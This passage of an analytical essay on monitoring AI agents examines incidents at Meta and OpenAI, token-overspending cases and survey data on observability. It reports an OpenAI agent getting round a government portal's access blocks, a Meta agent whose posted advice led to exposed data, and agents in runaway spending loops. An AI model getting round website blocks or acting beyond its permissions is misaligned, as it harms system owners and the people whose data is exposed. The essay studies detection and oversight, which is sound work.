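Srikumar and Nguyen use the Meta incident to show how slowly companies catch an agent's mistakes, but the agent did not expose the data directly. It only posted an answer, according to The Verge's account, reproduced in AI Incident Database's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026). A monitor looking for dangerous commands would have found only a forum post. The data was exposed for two hours, but that does not measure how long a monitor took to notice what the agent had done.

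Requiring approval for every post would have given the engineer a chance to stop the advice before it was posted. But the engineer would have had to notice that it was wrong, and people are often poor at finding faults in an agent's work. The post was already labelled as AI-generated, and the employee who followed the advice knew that it came from a bot. A check on the change that the employee then made might have worked better, because that change exposed the data. According to Engadget's *A Meta agentic AI sparked a security incident by acting without permission*, Meta's internal report mentions further issues that contributed to the breach, without specifying them.

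### A late discovery in Australia

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicines during an internal test. It visited a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. The portal blocked some of its requests, and the agent found a way round the blocks, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. It saw aggregate health statistics and the names of internal files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, and Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact relatively minor.

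OpenAI noticed the activity in August, when it searched past records for misbehaviour after the Hugging Face breach. It told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the event, by emailing a public mailbox for reporting security flaws. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’ to reveal* reports that OpenAI said it had spent the time since August checking the facts. The agent's actions went unnoticed for 44 to 74 days, depending on when in August OpenAI found them, and OpenAI took another 10 to 40 days to report them. A faster monitor would have shortened only the first delay. Emails and texts have since revealed delays within the government too, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

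The portal's owners also missed the intrusion. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why government systems had not detected it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). An agent's operator therefore can't count on a website's owner to warn them of an intrusion.

The late search succeeded only because OpenAI had kept the records, which is a reason to store logs even when no monitor reads them at the time. A simple rule might also have caught the agent in June by flagging logs in which a website refused access and the agent then reached the same material by another route. But agents often meet refusals and find legitimate alternatives, so the rule would need testing on ordinary runs before anyone relied on it.

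### Agents that overspend

Some failures need much less monitoring than these. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed cases from 2023 to 2026 in which agents spent more than their users intended, drawn from public bug reports for 21 frameworks, the software kits that developers use to build agents. Typically a call fails, the agent retries it, and nothing limits the total. Each attempt may cost only a few cents, but a loop can run up thousands of dollars before anyone notices. The paper also lists 47 other entries, most of them about frameworks that had no way to limit spending.

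A spending limit suits this problem because it measures the harm directly, whereas most monitors use a score to estimate whether an action is harmful. If a typical run costs $2 and the limit is $50, a runaway agent can lose about $50 instead of thousands. The limit will still produce a false alarm when a legitimate task costs more than $50, but a person can resolve that quickly by raising it. The limit does not stop a harmful action that costs a few cents.

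Khan tested how little code it takes to enforce a spending limit. For a single agent, a four-line counter and Khan's own much more elaborate tool both kept spending within the limit in all 30 runs. The counter can fail when several agents share a budget. Suppose two agents check the balance at once when $10 is left, and each then makes an $8 call. Together they spend $16. This kind of error appears in 11 of the catalogued cases. In Khan's test, a carelessly written version of the shared counter overspent in all 30 runs, while a version that made each agent wait until the other had recorded its spending never overspent.

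The limit has to be checked before a call, when nobody knows exactly what the call will cost. Khan's default method reserves four to six times the actual cost, so it might refuse a 50-cent call when less than $2 or $3 remains. A more exact estimate adds about 0.9 to 1.7 seconds per call, or three to six minutes over a run of 200 calls. Neither method gives a firm guarantee for reasoning models, because providers charge for hidden reasoning that the user's limit on output doesn't cover. This is a serious gap, since many agents now run on such models. For those models, Khan recommends relying first on the provider's own controls.

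### What a collection of failures leaves out

Khan found the 63 cases by searching for overspending, so they can't show how common it is, and Khan doesn't claim they do. Two people independently classified the reports, and they agreed well on which were real incidents but only moderately on what had caused them. The catalogue is therefore good evidence that overspending recurs in unrelated software, but weaker evidence about which cause matters most.

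The incidents at OpenAI and Meta are public because something went wrong, which makes the decision of 27 June hard to judge fairly. Suppose OpenAI's hacking tests set off 50 similar alerts that month, and 49 came from agents that attacked only what the test allowed. Stopping every time would have ended 49 harmless runs to prevent one breach. If each harmless run stopped wasted $20,000, the policy would save money only if the breach cost more than $980,000. With five alerts and one breach, the figure would be $80,000. OpenAI publishes neither the number of alerts nor the costs, and a warning looks clearer after a breach than it did at the time.

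Companies also learn of some failures much more easily than others. Hugging Face noticed its attackers and announced the breach before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI found the Medicare case because the breach prompted it to search old records. An agent that gives a customer the wrong refund is less likely to be discovered in either way. When a reviewer opens an alert and stops an agent in time, the case usually doesn't make the news, so published cases make monitoring look less effective than it is.

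On 27 June, trained staff traced an alert to its true source and still let the agent continue. This single case is enough to refute the assumption that every correct alert leads to the right response.

### Splunk's survey

Surveys cover organisations where nothing dramatic has happened. Splunk, a company that sells monitoring software, asked 2,050 IT and engineering professionals in ten countries about observability, the logging and monitoring that shows how computer systems are behaving. Help Net Security's *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations* summarises the 2026 results:

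| Finding | Share |
|---|---:|
| Observability costs more than the infrastructure it monitors | 57% |
| Respondent can reliably catch a model's invented answers | 58% |
| Organisation has not decided who is responsible for a misbehaving agent | 38% |

The 57% figure covers the monitoring of all kinds of computer systems, many of which have nothing to do with AI, so it doesn't support Partnership on AI's claim that monitoring can cost as much as running agents. A company could spend far more on observability than on its servers and still add an agent monitor cheaply, since the computing cost of automated checks depends mainly on their design.

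Half of the respondents' organisations had also received an unexpectedly large bill for monitoring data that year. In Elastic's *The Landscape of Observability in 2026 Report*, 67% of more than 500 IT decision-makers reported unexpected costs from observability tools. Elastic sells such tools too, so the surveys may share a bias, but neither company has an obvious reason to exaggerate the cost of its own kind of product unless it hopes to sell a cheaper one. Together, the results make it fairly likely that these bills are hard to predict, though they don't show that agents are the cause.

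The 58% figure measures confidence more than skill. A team can count only the invented answers it notices, so a team that misses most of them may believe it catches nearly all. In one experiment, programmers who missed a hidden fault in code were usually confident in that code. More than half of Splunk's respondents said they had no way to measure whether agents correctly diagnose system failures. If both figures cover everyone surveyed, at least 8% claimed to catch invented answers reliably but had no way to measure whether their agents' diagnoses were correct.

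With 2,050 respondents, the random error in each percentage is only about two points, so a larger survey would improve the results little. Splunk would learn more by planting invented answers and counting how many each team caught.

Splunk's respondents also described the time engineers spend checking an agent's reasoning before they trust it, which computing bills don't include. They call this the "verification tax". A large majority said agents help them spot problems sooner, but 14% said recovery from failures had become slower since agents arrived. In the previous year's survey (Splunk, 2025), nearly half of respondents thought monitoring AI had made their jobs harder. These are impressions, but people are probably better at judging whether their work has become harder than at estimating how many errors they miss.

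Respondents can say from direct knowledge who is responsible, so the 38% figure is probably the most reliable of the three. Help Net Security describes an agent stuck in a loop that sends thousands of requests a minute to an internal service. Engineers see a performance fault, while the security team sees what looks like an attack. Something similar happened at OpenAI on 4 July, when the agents' activity overloaded the shared server. One team had known about the message board for weeks, but the people who handled the failure did not. Naming one person to receive every report about an agent would cost very little and might have connected what the two groups knew. It would not have produced an alert between 8 and 13 July, when no monitor was reading the agents' reasoning.
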